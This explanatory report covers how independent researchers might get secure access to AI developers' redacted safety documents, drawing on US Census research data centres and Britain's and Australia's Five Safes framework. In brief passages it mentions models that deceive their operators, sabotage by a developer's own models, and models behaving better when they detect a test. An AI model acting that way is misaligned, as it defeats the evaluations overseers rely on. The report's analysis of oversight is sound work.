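# Secure access for independent researchers to AI developers' safety documents

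## What AI safety documents contain and why outsiders cannot simply read them

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, whether it deceives the people running it and whether its safeguards hold. Their safety documents record the results, the conclusions they draw from them and the accidents that happen along the way. The companies publish some of this material and withhold the rest, usually on the grounds that releasing it would be dangerous or costly. Outsiders who want to check a company's claim that a model is safe therefore have to rely on evidence the company holds. Statistical agencies and social media platforms have faced similar problems with tax records and user data, and have tried several ways of giving researchers conditional access.

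Developers vary widely in how much they publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, but outsiders cannot tell. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Its August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026): misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

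### What the documents hold

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. To illustrate the parts of one, suppose a company called Larkfield has built a model called Wren, and its staff have written the following.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Main text | The argument: Wren gives a novice little help towards a biological weapon, because it lacks some of the knowledge and a filter blocks most requests about the rest |
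| Appendix A | Evaluation results: scores on 1,200 laboratory questions, the test conditions, transcripts of Wren's answers |
| Appendix B | Safeguard tests: the prompts that testers used to get past the filter, and how often each one worked |
| Appendix C | Training record: data sources, methods, computing power, suppliers |
| Appendix D | Incident log, including nine days in March when the filter was off for one customer, with extracts from users' chats |
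| Appendix E | An audit report by an outside firm, which disputes one conclusion in the main text |

Larkfield could turn the main text into a safety case by rewriting it as a structured argument that Wren is safe enough for one particular use, with each claim tied to its evidence. Real reports have much the same structure. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considers sabotage by the company's own models as its first threat and argues through numbered claims, starting with what to expect given experience of earlier models and the incentives in training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook on catastrophic risk, requires each report to cover the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

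A researcher who wants to check Larkfield's argument needs the appendices more than the main text. A score on 1,200 questions means little without the test conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely gives those conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that a reviewer needs to know how the model will be used: who will have it, what tools and network access it will get, and who will step in when something goes wrong.

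### Four reasons for secrecy

Anthropic states in its policy that its reasons for redaction, the removal of passages before others may read a document, "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Legal obligations mostly protect some other interest, such as a supplier's trade secret or national security, so it is more useful to sort the reasons by the harm that disclosure would do.

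Personal data is the most familiar reason for restricting access. Larkfield's incident log contains users' chats, and the users never agreed to let strangers read them. Removing names helps, and a researcher studying the filter loses little without them, but readers can sometimes identify the author of a long chat from its contents.

Commercial secrets are harder to handle because a training method is also evidence about safety. A rival could copy the methods in Appendix C, and Larkfield would bear the loss. But if Larkfield trained Wren on questions resembling those in its own safety tests, a researcher needs to know that before believing the scores, even though a competitor might want the same details. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

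Information that would help an attacker or weapon-maker is different because the public bears the harm if it is released. The prompts in Appendix B work for anyone who reads them, so few people would want Larkfield to publish the whole appendix. A researcher can often manage with the success rates alone, unless she doubts them and needs the prompts to check.

That leaves facts that merely embarrass the developer, such as the nine days in March. No company lists embarrassment as a ground for redaction, but the motive is real. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that deeper scrutiny can expose poor performance or poor risk management, which can damage the developer's reputation and perhaps create legal liability. Safety researchers are often looking for exactly these facts.

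Suppose Larkfield publishes its report with half a page of the incident log blacked out and labelled "public safety". The missing text may describe a trick that someone used while the filter was off, or it may record only that the filter was off. Larkfield would be about equally likely to use the same label in either case, so the reader can rely only on the trust she already had in the company. A fuller explanation would help, but one with enough detail would reveal the secret. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its public reports and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that many of these justifications will be "very high-level".

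Some labels are vaguer still. Anthropic explains in the opening notice of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, information useful to attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". A company can have decent reasons to hold back unfinished work, but the last label would also cover an unflattering draft.

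Readers can count the redactions in a public report, but they cannot see what was never included or know which questions nobody asked the company. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's February report, it drew on five passages missing from the public version. It also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much the August report revealed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

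Developers do not always hide what embarrasses them. In that same August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on about 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This is decent evidence of candour, but it cannot settle what any particular redaction hides, since readers see only the embarrassments that the company chose to reveal.

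The obvious remedy is to have an outsider read the redacted text. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR everything it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to say publicly whether they accept its reasons for the redactions, and whether any redacted material bears on their disagreements with the report. But such a review is compulsory only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's governance, requests one, or when a report on a model that can automate AI research is so heavily redacted that a public reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leadership, its board or the Trust decides whether the redactions are that heavy, although at least 200 employees see the full text and could object.

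### Access to a model and access to documents

Anyone with a subscription can put questions to Wren, but access to the model is different from access to the documents about it. Much of the field still uses terms from Casper and colleagues to describe types of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), and retrain it. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model: documentation, code, training data, deployment details and internal evaluation findings. As of early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had used black-box access, and the auditors had received little more than summary documents.

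They argue that an auditor with access to documents can design better tests, because she knows what the developer has already tried and can reuse code that took weeks to tune. The documents also give her clues about where to look. For example, if an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training feedback, particular biases become likely. She can also trace a fault back to a decision and see how the developer reacted when its own staff found the problem. Larkfield's nine days are a clearer example of why documents matter, because no amount of questioning Wren in June will reveal that its filter was off in March.

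The argument has since grown stronger because some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave better when they detect a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this could undermine the value of behavioural tests, and proposes deeper access, including to the model's internals. Training records offer some of the same benefit because they do not change when someone examines them, though a developer can write them selectively. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) accordingly grades both the information evaluators receive and their access to the model. Its lowest level combines black-box access, limited disclosures and at least 20 business days of work, and supports "no more than basic assurance".

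Casper and colleagues proposed three kinds of protection against leaks. Technical protection keeps the model on the developer's servers while auditors run tests remotely, perhaps after developing them on a mock copy. For physical protection, they suggested secure research environments at the developer's premises, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose about 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Legal protection borrows confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest rules from financial auditing. Casper and colleagues added that employees may pose a bigger risk of leaks than auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire them.

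This was little more than a reasonable argument by analogy. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors work under legal regimes that AI auditing lacked, and the paper concedes that without such a regime, visiting auditors might not be as disciplined as developers' own staff. The technical protections also suit model weights better than documents. A researcher can run a computation on weights without seeing them, but she has to read a document to use it, and she will remember what she read after she leaves.

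The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reported in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that commenters had named lack of access as a chief barrier to accountability. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* and concluded that researchers could not get the deeper access to internal data and documentation that some research requires. The developers controlled access and could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

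### Auditors, regulators and researchers

Three kinds of outsider might read Larkfield's appendices. An auditor checks Larkfield's claims under a contract with the company, which usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that the terms are set case by case and seldom public, and that developers can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication. A regulator has legal powers and, depending on the jurisdiction, may be able to demand documents without Larkfield's consent. An independent researcher has no such contract or powers. Harrington and Vermeulen define external researchers as people who do not work in-house for a developer and who do research on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission. The independent ones among them choose their own questions, including ones that neither Larkfield nor its auditor thought to ask.

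Researchers do not automatically get access to documents that a government holds. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the US government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

Brundage and colleagues come close to saying that the public could simply rely on auditors. They argue that many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so independent auditors should read them and publish conclusions that others can trust. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's own investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and a developer can get away with hiring friendly ones.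 Outside scientists also have different incentives from company staff, since they share the danger and stand to gain much less from speed. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, though she accepts that some redaction for intellectual property is unavoidable. Cotra seems right about verdicts, but some evidence has to stay confidential, and the alternative to trusting one hired firm with it is to let more people read it under controlled conditions.

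### The choices every access scheme must make

Any such arrangement, whether for tax records or for Larkfield's incident log, has to settle six things.

- Who is admitted? A scheme might accept a few named firms, anyone at a university, or anyone with a sound project. Rules that require a research organisation can shut out people at advocacy groups, as Harrington and Vermeulen point out.
- Who decides? It could be the data holder (the body that has the confidential material), a regulator or an independent panel. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A developer that sets the terms can also narrow them.
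- Where does the reading happen? The options run from the researcher's own computer, through a monitored laptop or remote desktop, to a locked room on the company's premises.
- What may leave? Researchers might take out notes, quotations, statistics or only their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Weeks later Reuters reported, from two people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication.
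- Who checks it? If the developer does, it can remove an embarrassing finding along with a dangerous one. Anthropic keeps a right to sign off reports by firms new to the work, writes Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, while evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI usually takes out secret details and lets reviewers say when the cuts were large.
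- What happens to rule-breakers? The companies' stated fear is that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, and the precautions under discussion include having staff watch them work and barring them from serving two developers at once. Brundage and colleagues propose liability for breach of contract and professional sanctions. They would bind the developer too: where a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

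## US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers

US statistical agencies had to make most of these choices decades before AI developers did. In 1982, the Census Bureau first gave outside researchers a sworn status that allowed them access to confidential records, according to the American Economic Association's *The Evolving Federal Data Ecosystem* (2024). That arrangement grew into a network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly on university campuses and inside Federal Reserve Banks. There were 37 centers in February 2026, up from 33 in mid-2024, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page. Each is a secure research environment, where approved people work on confidential material and everything is checked before it leaves. The material includes people's answers to censuses and surveys, figures from individual firms, and some tax records.

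Suppose an economist named Dana Ruiz wants to know what happens to nurses' pay when a small town loses its hospital. Public data files don't show which small town each nurse lives in, so she needs the confidential files.

### From proposal to oath

Ruiz starts with the administrator of her nearest centre, who will probably ask for a two- or three-page outline and then help her through several drafts. She files the finished proposal through the Standard Application Process, a single online application for confidential data from 16 federal statistical agencies. Congress called for the process in 2018, and the portal opened in December 2022. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) manages it for the other agencies. The catalogue lists 1,564 datasets, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

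At least two subject specialists review a proposal for Census data, and other staff check its policy implications, its disclosure risk and whether the data exist. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists the criteria. Ruiz must show that her purpose is statistical, that public data are not enough, that she can finish the work and that it will not damage public trust in the Bureau. The law lets the Bureau admit outsiders only to help with its own work, so she must also offer it a benefit in at least one of thirteen categories. She might offer to test how accurately a survey records nurses' hours.

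These conditions give the data holder a lot of control over which questions researchers can study. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) rule out legal, regulatory and commercial uses, tell applicants not to make specific policy recommendations, and warn that the Bureau may refuse sensitive topics. Ruiz can propose to measure the effect of a hospital closure, but her proposal should not recommend how Congress could prevent one. Even a strong proposal does not give a researcher a right to be admitted.

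Agencies have 12 weeks to decide on an application for data from one agency and 24 weeks for data from several. In 2025 these decisions took an average of 53 and 129 days, respectively. Applicants can appeal a refusal.

After approval, Ruiz applies for Special Sworn Status, which makes her a kind of temporary Bureau employee. She gives fingerprints, fills in a background questionnaire about her homes, jobs and foreign travel, and attends an interview. The Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months. Applicants must have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months and be affiliated with an American institution, but they need not be citizens. If Ruiz later works abroad for three months or more, the Bureau suspends her status.

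She then swears an oath of confidentiality that binds her for life. If she breaks it, she faces the same penalties as a Bureau employee: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both, according to the Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026). However, the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that the confidentiality statute sets a maximum fine of $5,000, which a general federal law on fines may override.

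Ruiz's costs depend on whose data she uses and where she works. The Census Bureau does not charge her directly, but the National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 for a sworn-status application, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) expected to charge $7,744 for the first year of a project approved in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and roughly $2,000 for each later year. The centre may also charge for the seat. If Ruiz wants her own records about named people linked to the Census Bureau's, she should expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset.

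### Working in the centre

The room holds no data. Ruiz sits at a terminal without a hard drive and works on the Bureau's servers through a secure connection. She has no access to the internet or e-mail there, and she cannot bring a laptop or a memory stick. She may keep her phone and play music stored on it, but she has to step outside to take a call. Her handwritten notes stay in the room. She must not open the door for anyone else, even a fellow researcher who has forgotten his badge.

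The rules still apply when Ruiz leaves the building. She may not discuss an uncleared result with her co-author over lunch, although both have sworn the same oath. They can talk freely through a chat program inside the system.

Some projects qualify for remote access, but not those that use federal tax information. New researchers have to start in a centre, and nobody may work from overseas.

The Bureau's penalties for breaking these rules increase with each offence. Suppose Ruiz e-mails her co-author a number that the Bureau would have cleared if she had asked. For a first offence, the Bureau suspends her access and normally sends her a warning letter, copied to her head of department. A second brings a one-year ban on applying for new projects and usually a letter to the university's president, and a third brings a lifetime ban. If the number exposes confidential information, the Bureau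 suspends her sworn status immediately and may refer the case for prosecution. Two breaches at the same centre within a year can close it, so the host university has a good reason to care how visiting researchers behave.

### How the output check works

Ruiz cannot take any result away until staff have reviewed it, because a table about a group can reveal something about one of its members. Suppose she asks to release this table, which covers a single town.

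| Occupation | People | Average income | Reporting a disability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teachers | 40 | $61,000 | 6 |
| Nurses | 25 | $72,000 | 4 |
| Vets | 2 | $150,000 | 1 |
| Pharmacists | 1 | $118,000 | 1 |

Everyone in town knows the pharmacist, so the last row reveals her income and her disability. The figures for the vets combine two people, but each vet can work out the other's. Their incomes must add up to $300,000, so a vet who earns $130,000 can tell that the other earns $170,000. She can also work out her colleague's answer about disability from her own.

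To protect confidentiality, the Census Bureau requires a minimum number of people or firms behind each figure. A median can be one real person's income, so the Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) requires researchers to instead average at least 11 observations around the middle. It allows them to report a highest or lowest value only if at least 11 observations share it.

Deleting the bottom two rows would not make Ruiz's work safe. Suppose she releases the average income of all 25 nurses, $72,000. Some months later she releases the average for the 24 nurses under 65, which is $71,000. Each group is reasonably large, but a reader can subtract one total from the other:

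- All nurses: 25 × $72,000 = $1,800,000
- Nurses under 65: 24 × $71,000 = $1,704,000
- Difference: $96,000

The one nurse aged 65 or over therefore earns $96,000. Rounding the averages does little to protect this information. The Bureau allows at most four significant figures, which here means rounding to the nearest $10, so each average is within $5 of its true value and the recovered income is within $245. The Bureau also has rules for rounding headcounts, which make the calculation harder, but somebody in a small town may already know how many nurses there are.

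The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) calls the group that appears through subtraction an "implicit sample." In its example, releasing the same analysis for all adults in a survey and for homeowners reveals results for the adults who do not own homes. Ruiz has to identify every implicit sample and usually show that it passes the same tests as the groups she meant to study. She can skip the tests on an implicit sample if she releases different statistics for the larger and smaller groups, because one result can't then be subtracted from the other.

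Besides checking each table, Ruiz must compare her request with her own earlier releases, with other projects and with official publications. If she publishes early results, then drops three people from her sample and publishes again, a reader could compare the two versions to isolate those three people. The Bureau therefore strongly discourages researchers from taking results out of the data center unless they intend to publish them. Researchers also keep a running count of the estimates they have released from each sample, because an attacker with enough statistics can start to reconstruct the records behind them.

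Figures about businesses need another test, since one firm can dominate a total. For example, twelve bakeries might have combined sales of $10 million, with $7 million from the largest, $2.7 million from the second and $0.3 million from the other ten. The second bakery can subtract its own sales from the total and get $7.3 million, which is about 4% above the largest bakery's actual sales. Under the "p-percent rule", a total fails if the second-largest firm can use it to estimate the largest firm's contribution to within *p* per cent. The Bureau keeps the value of *p* secret and treats revealing it as a disclosure. A researcher may therefore be unable to explain fully why a number is missing from her paper.

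To get a result released, Ruiz writes a memo describing it and supplies the counts behind every figure. The centre's administrator reviews the request first. A disclosure avoidance officer at the Bureau then approves it or sends it to the Disclosure Review Board, which handles unusual, very large or risky requests. The Bureau advises allowing six weeks, although FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) advised eight. If Ruiz wants to release only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant, she can expect an answer in about a week.

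Ruiz's small-town estimates will probably take longer. The Bureau considers estimates for places with fewer people than the least populous state high-risk, and often requires noise, meaning small random changes to the figures. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent, banned noise in its statistical products and made coarser figures the preferred protection, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*. The Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* reports that Census leaders said the order does not cover research-centre papers that carry the standard disclaimer. The ban could still affect Ruiz indirectly, because a reader can subtract her results from official tables, and the subtraction is more reliable when those tables contain no noise.

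Computer code and written notes go through review too. A program may usually refer to incomes above $100,000, but not to incomes above $104,326, because such an exact cut-off looks as if it came from the data. Notes get a full review even when they contain no numbers, because of what the 2024 procedures call "the imprecise nature of research notes".

### The record

The centres had 572 active projects in September 2023, on subjects from job creation to inequality between generations. About 375 of them used Census data. Every project that uses the Census Bureau's internal data must produce at least one working paper and a technical report that lets the Bureau's staff reproduce the promised benefits.

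The research data centers' record on confidentiality is hard to judge. The Census Bureau's handbook describes at length what happens after a breach, but gives no figures on how many there have been. Even a published count of zero would show only that nobody had noticed a breach. System logs can show that a researcher opened a file she had no reason to open, but not that she told a friend what someone in it earns. A long record without known breaches would therefore be decent evidence that wholesale theft is rare, but weaker evidence that researchers rarely reveal confidential details in conversation.

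If the review takes the 2025 average for a single agency and the background check goes to plan, Ruiz waits about five or six months before she sees a record. The Bureau says a typical project lasts 36 to 60 months. Economists and officials at an American Economic Association meeting in January 2024 thought these timelines suited people who could take on multiyear projects with uncertain results, which early-career researchers often cannot. They also said that grant-makers want preliminary results, but getting them from confidential data takes significant time and money before any grant is awarded.

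That trap is worse at poorer universities. A researcher at a large research university is more likely to have institutional support for early work, and her university may already belong to the consortium that funds the local centre. Smaller colleges may be unable to pay the fees to join. *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, a federally funded study from America's DataHub Consortium, found a different problem among non-profits and governments, which did not seem to regard the centres as relevant to them. Some researchers from under-represented groups or institutions found the idea of mentoring condescending because they were already well trained. This suggests that help with fees and paperwork would be more useful to them than research training.

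In 2025 the system ran short of staff. Four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application window or withdrew datasets, according to NCSES. The four included some important data sources, but not the Census Bureau.

- The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing applications in March, though it still checked output from existing projects.
- The tax agency's statistics division postponed its yearly application window in May. A freeze on personnel work had already left it unable to bring in the researchers whose projects it approved in 2024.
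- The agency behind the national survey on drug use paused new applications in June, and planned to start again in January 2026.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended all but six of its restricted datasets in July. It cancelled pending and ongoing projects on the suspended data, except for some work on fatal injuries, which it allowed to run until June 2026. The six that stayed open account for about 80% of its applications.

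Researchers submitted 317 applications across the system in 2025, down from an average of about 437 a year in the previous two years, partly because of the missing tax window. Several agencies had resumed hiring by mid-2026, but the American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that the agencies still had substantially fewer staff and less purchasing power than before 2025, and raised serious concerns about their long-term capacity.

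The pauses show that a legal route to data is of little use without staff to run it. The right to appeal a refusal does little for applicants whose applications no one is reviewing. Congress had required prompt decisions, and federal policy set the deadlines. When agencies could not meet them, the White House budget office issued guidance on notifying applicants and asked for regular updates.

### Which safeguards depend on statistics

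Much of this system, including the background check, the oath, the threat of prison and the room without internet, would protect other confidential material, such as a memo, about as well as it protects census records. An AI developer could copy the room and the vetting immediately, but criminal penalties for breaking the oath would require a new law.

The rest works because Ruiz wants to know about nurses in general, so she loses little when the Bureau hides the individuals. By law, researchers may use the data to describe groups, but nobody may use them to make decisions about a specific person or business. Even revealing that a particular firm is in the data counts as a disclosure.

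A safety researcher reading Larkfield's incident log, by contrast, usually wants to find out what the company did. A minimum-count rule would block the finding about the nine days without a filter, because it concerns one company, one customer and one event. The rule would work well for a table of how many users made dangerous requests, because the researcher does not need to know who they were. But much of the remaining safety documentation is prose about single events and decisions, which a reviewer cannot clear by checking counts.

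The Census Bureau also has less to fear from the results than Larkfield, which would be checking findings about itself. The Bureau's confidentiality rules protect the people and firms that answered its surveys, and it considers finding faults in its data one of the benefits a researcher can offer.

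## The Five Safes framework in Britain and Australia

The US centers follow detailed rules, many of which make sense only for statistics. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) started instead from a short list of questions that could be asked about almost any confidential material. In early 2003 its board received a proposal for a "virtual research data centre", where academics could analyse confidential records under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a framework that divided the problem into four parts: the project, the people, the setting and the outputs. By 2008 the framework had a fifth part, the data, so that it could also describe files that anyone may download.

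*The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) reports that academic groups in Britain and the US adopted the idea from 2005, and that national statistical agencies from Mexico to Norway now describe their research centres in these terms. A New Zealand researcher suggested the name "Five Safes" in the early 2010s. Ritchie wrote some of the first accounts of the framework and is still its main defender, so he is not neutral, but he is frank about its limits.

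### Five questions about one dataset

Suppose a British transport agency holds a file on all 60,000 of the country's bus drivers, with each driver's name, address, age, depot, shifts, sick leave and diagnoses. A researcher, Priya Nair, wants to use it to find out whether night shifts make drivers ill. The agency would ask five questions before deciding whether to give her access.

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? The agency considers whether Nair's study is lawful and ethical, who would benefit, and what happens to the data when she finishes.
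- Safe people: how far can it trust her? She needs the right skills, and perhaps training, and she has to be the sort of person who follows procedures.
- Safe settings: how much does the place where she works protect the data? A good setting prevents unauthorised use and makes it likely that someone will notice an honest mistake.
- Safe data: is the level of detail right? Nair needs enough to do the study and no more.
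- Safe outputs: could her published results reveal something about an individual driver?

The word "safe" is unfortunate, because it suggests a test that each part must pass. Green and Ritchie treat the five as scales. The agency can set each one high or low, provided that the combination is good enough. They illustrate this with three ways of releasing a single dataset, which would look roughly like this for the bus drivers:

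| | Open file on the web | Download under licence | Secure research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | No check | Online application | Full application, with human review |
| People | Anyone | Anyone who accepts the licence | Researchers who have done compulsory training |
| Setting | Any computer | The researcher's own computer, with online guidance | An isolated system |
| Outputs | No check | No check | Staff review every result |
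| Data | Fully anonymous, such as average sick leave by region | Individual records with little geographical detail | Everything except names and other direct identifiers |

The open file is harmless but no use to Nair, who needs to compare drivers at the same depot. The licensed file has individual drivers but leaves out their depots. She can get the detail she needs only in the secure environment, because the agency has tightened the other four controls there. An agency that cannot afford staff to review results has to remove more detail from the data instead.

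Ritchie recommends deciding how detailed the data should be only after the agency knows who wants to use the data, why, and where they will work. This is a suggestion rather than a rule, since the level of detail is sometimes fixed in advance. It is nearly always fixed for a written document, because removing detail from a paragraph often leaves nothing worth reading, whereas a record usually remains usable when an address is replaced with a region.

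The five controls also affect one another. Researchers make more mistakes on a computer system that is hard to use, and even a good system works badly if nobody has taught them to use it. Green and Ritchie suggest that designers ask which problems training cannot fix, such as "the human fondness for short cuts". They argue that an agency can plan each control separately, but then has to check that the assumptions behind each still hold when it combines them.

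### How Britain approves researchers and checks results

When ONS drew up the framework, researchers' access to its business data was still governed by a 1947 law written for an agency that published tables. It took extensive legal negotiation to show that giving researchers access was lawful. In 2007 a new act created a simpler route for an "approved researcher". The Digital Economy Act 2017 built most of the framework into law. It sets out principles for research access and provides for the accreditation of projects, people, settings and outputs, under the supervision of the UK Statistics Authority. The act treats data as the residual element, as Ritchie recommends.

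Accreditation means checking in advance whether a person or facility is fit for the purpose. The law can then state the purpose as a principle and leave out most of the detail. For example, it can require only "appropriate" training, where a detailed rule might require researchers to meet the civil service's hiring criteria. It can also let a research centre choose its own computing system and prove that it is secure, rather than imposing the government's standard.

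Ritchie and Green, in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, compare the choice between rules and principles to tax policy. A government can list every expense that a firm may deduct, but then firms look for loopholes and officials spend their time closing them. Or it can allow only genuine business expenses and have experts judge each return. The second approach makes loopholes nearly worthless but gives firms more reason to misdescribe what they did. An access scheme based on principles has the same weakness, so it needs reviewers who can tell when an applicant is misrepresenting a project.

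Since 2004, trainers have used the framework to teach researchers about confidentiality. Ritchie and Tava's *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?* describes an exercise in which trainees rank the five safes by how much they should worry about each. Over the years, trainees have made a good case for each one. The trainers usually favour safe people, and advise knowing who the users are and designing the rest around them.

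In Britain, the projects part of the framework draws the most complaints. The organisations that own the data judge whether each project serves the public good, a broader test than the Census Bureau's requirement that a project benefit its own work. But approval covers a specific set of variables. Ed Humpherson, who heads regulation at the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, gives the example of a researcher looking for links between wealth and health, who may not know in advance which variables matter and may have to apply again if she guesses wrong. His office recommended in July 2023 that the Statistics Authority review the framework, and he has since raised the possibility of approving broad programmes of research instead.

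Ritchie told Humpherson that the delay also perversely leads researchers to protect themselves by asking for as much data as they can at the start. Nair might need ten variables and request forty. In that case, strict control of projects has loosened control of data, and a reviewer looking at one question at a time would miss this kind of interaction.

Judgement matters most with results. The US system relies heavily on fixed minimum counts. Green and Ritchie prefer to treat a minimum count as a rule of thumb and let a researcher appeal if her result is important and she can show that it does not identify anyone.

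Suppose the usual minimum is ten drivers, and Nair wants to report that four of the 30 drivers with a rare muscle disease took no sick leave. A fixed rule would block the figure. Yet a reader who knows that his neighbour is one of the 30 cannot tell from it whether the neighbour is one of the four. The finding could be useful because it suggests that some people with the disease can keep working. A sensible checker would approve it, provided that no other published table narrows the group down.

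The opposite mistake, releasing a table that reveals private information, is worse. Suppose Nair reports that all 12 drivers at one depot have taken leave for depression. The table passes a simple minimum-count rule of ten, but everyone at the depot could learn from it about the health of every driver there. A checker who considered what readers could learn from the table would stop it at once.

Green and Ritchie accept that a system based on judgement can be less clear to users and may raise fears of uneven treatment, so they consider a transparent process essential. Such a system also needs staff who understand the research. But prose has no counts to check, so there is no real alternative to judgement.

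### Australia writes the questions into law

Until 2014 the Australian federal government kept its data closed by default. After a critical review by the public auditors, the Australian Bureau of Statistics decided to move towards opening its data to researchers by default and adopted the Five Safes to govern access. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, then reviewed data sharing across government and recommended in 2017 that the rest of government adopt and develop the Bureau's approach.

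Ritchie and Green argue that officials who hold confidential data have strong incentives to be too cautious. This seems right, because leaks make the news while studies prevented by a refusal go unnoticed. Their remedy is opening by default, in which officials start out intending to share the data and work out how to arrange access. Officials also count the benefits lost by refusing, and judge risks on evidence about how people actually behave instead of on worst cases.

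A new office, the National Data Commissioner, began two years of consultation and drafting in 2018. Ritchie and Tava found that most of the concerns people raised were about projects. People asked who decides what is in the public interest, how to stop a recipient reusing data for another purpose, and what happens to the data afterwards.

Ritchie and Tava concluded that the data holder should not be the only judge of such questions. Refusing access may seem harmless to the holder while hurting everybody who would have gained from the research. Some damage to the holder's reputation can be acceptable if the public benefit is large. A holder that decides alone is likely to put its reputation ahead of that benefit, as Larkfield might with its nine days without a filter.

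Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act became law in 2022. It requires federal data sharing to follow five "data sharing principles", which are the Five Safes under another name. The government had dropped the word "safe" partly because people outside the field kept taking it literally.

Culnane and Rubinstein (2020), in *Consultation Response "Data Availability and Transparency Bill"*, objected that the principles in the draft put no technical barrier in the way of a dishonest user. A company could receive data for an approved purpose, use them to train an AI model for targeted advertising, and delete the originals. Nobody would notice, because the enforcement measures were aimed at obvious breaches, such as publishing a whole dataset online. They also complained that the government would settle the rules for accrediting users only after the law had passed, and that the bill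 seemed to let large benefits outweigh risks that the parties had assessed for themselves.

They conceded that such a scheme might be acceptable for users with little motive to cheat, such as those who depend on getting data again. Many academics are in that position, but the need for future access is a weaker protection against people who spend only a few months in a research group.

### What survives of the critique

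Culnane and Rubinstein attached to their submission a paper they had written with David Watts, *Not Fit for Purpose*. It is a short and rather fierce attack on the whole framework. Green and Ritchie answered parts of it in 2023, and four of the disagreements matter for anyone designing access to confidential documents.

The first criticism, from Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, is that the framework offers no objective standard of safety. Perfect safety would require giving nobody access and deleting the data. Anything less falls on an undefined scale, so an organisation can declare itself safe without being so. They say cryptographers do better because they state how strong an attacker a key can resist and until when.

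Green and Ritchie call part of this a straw man, because the framework never promised absolute safety. They also deny that better numbers are available. Software can calculate to many decimal places the risk that someone will be identified, but the result depends on the analyst's assumptions about the attacker's motives, knowledge and time. No model can give the probability that an authorised user will sell the data.

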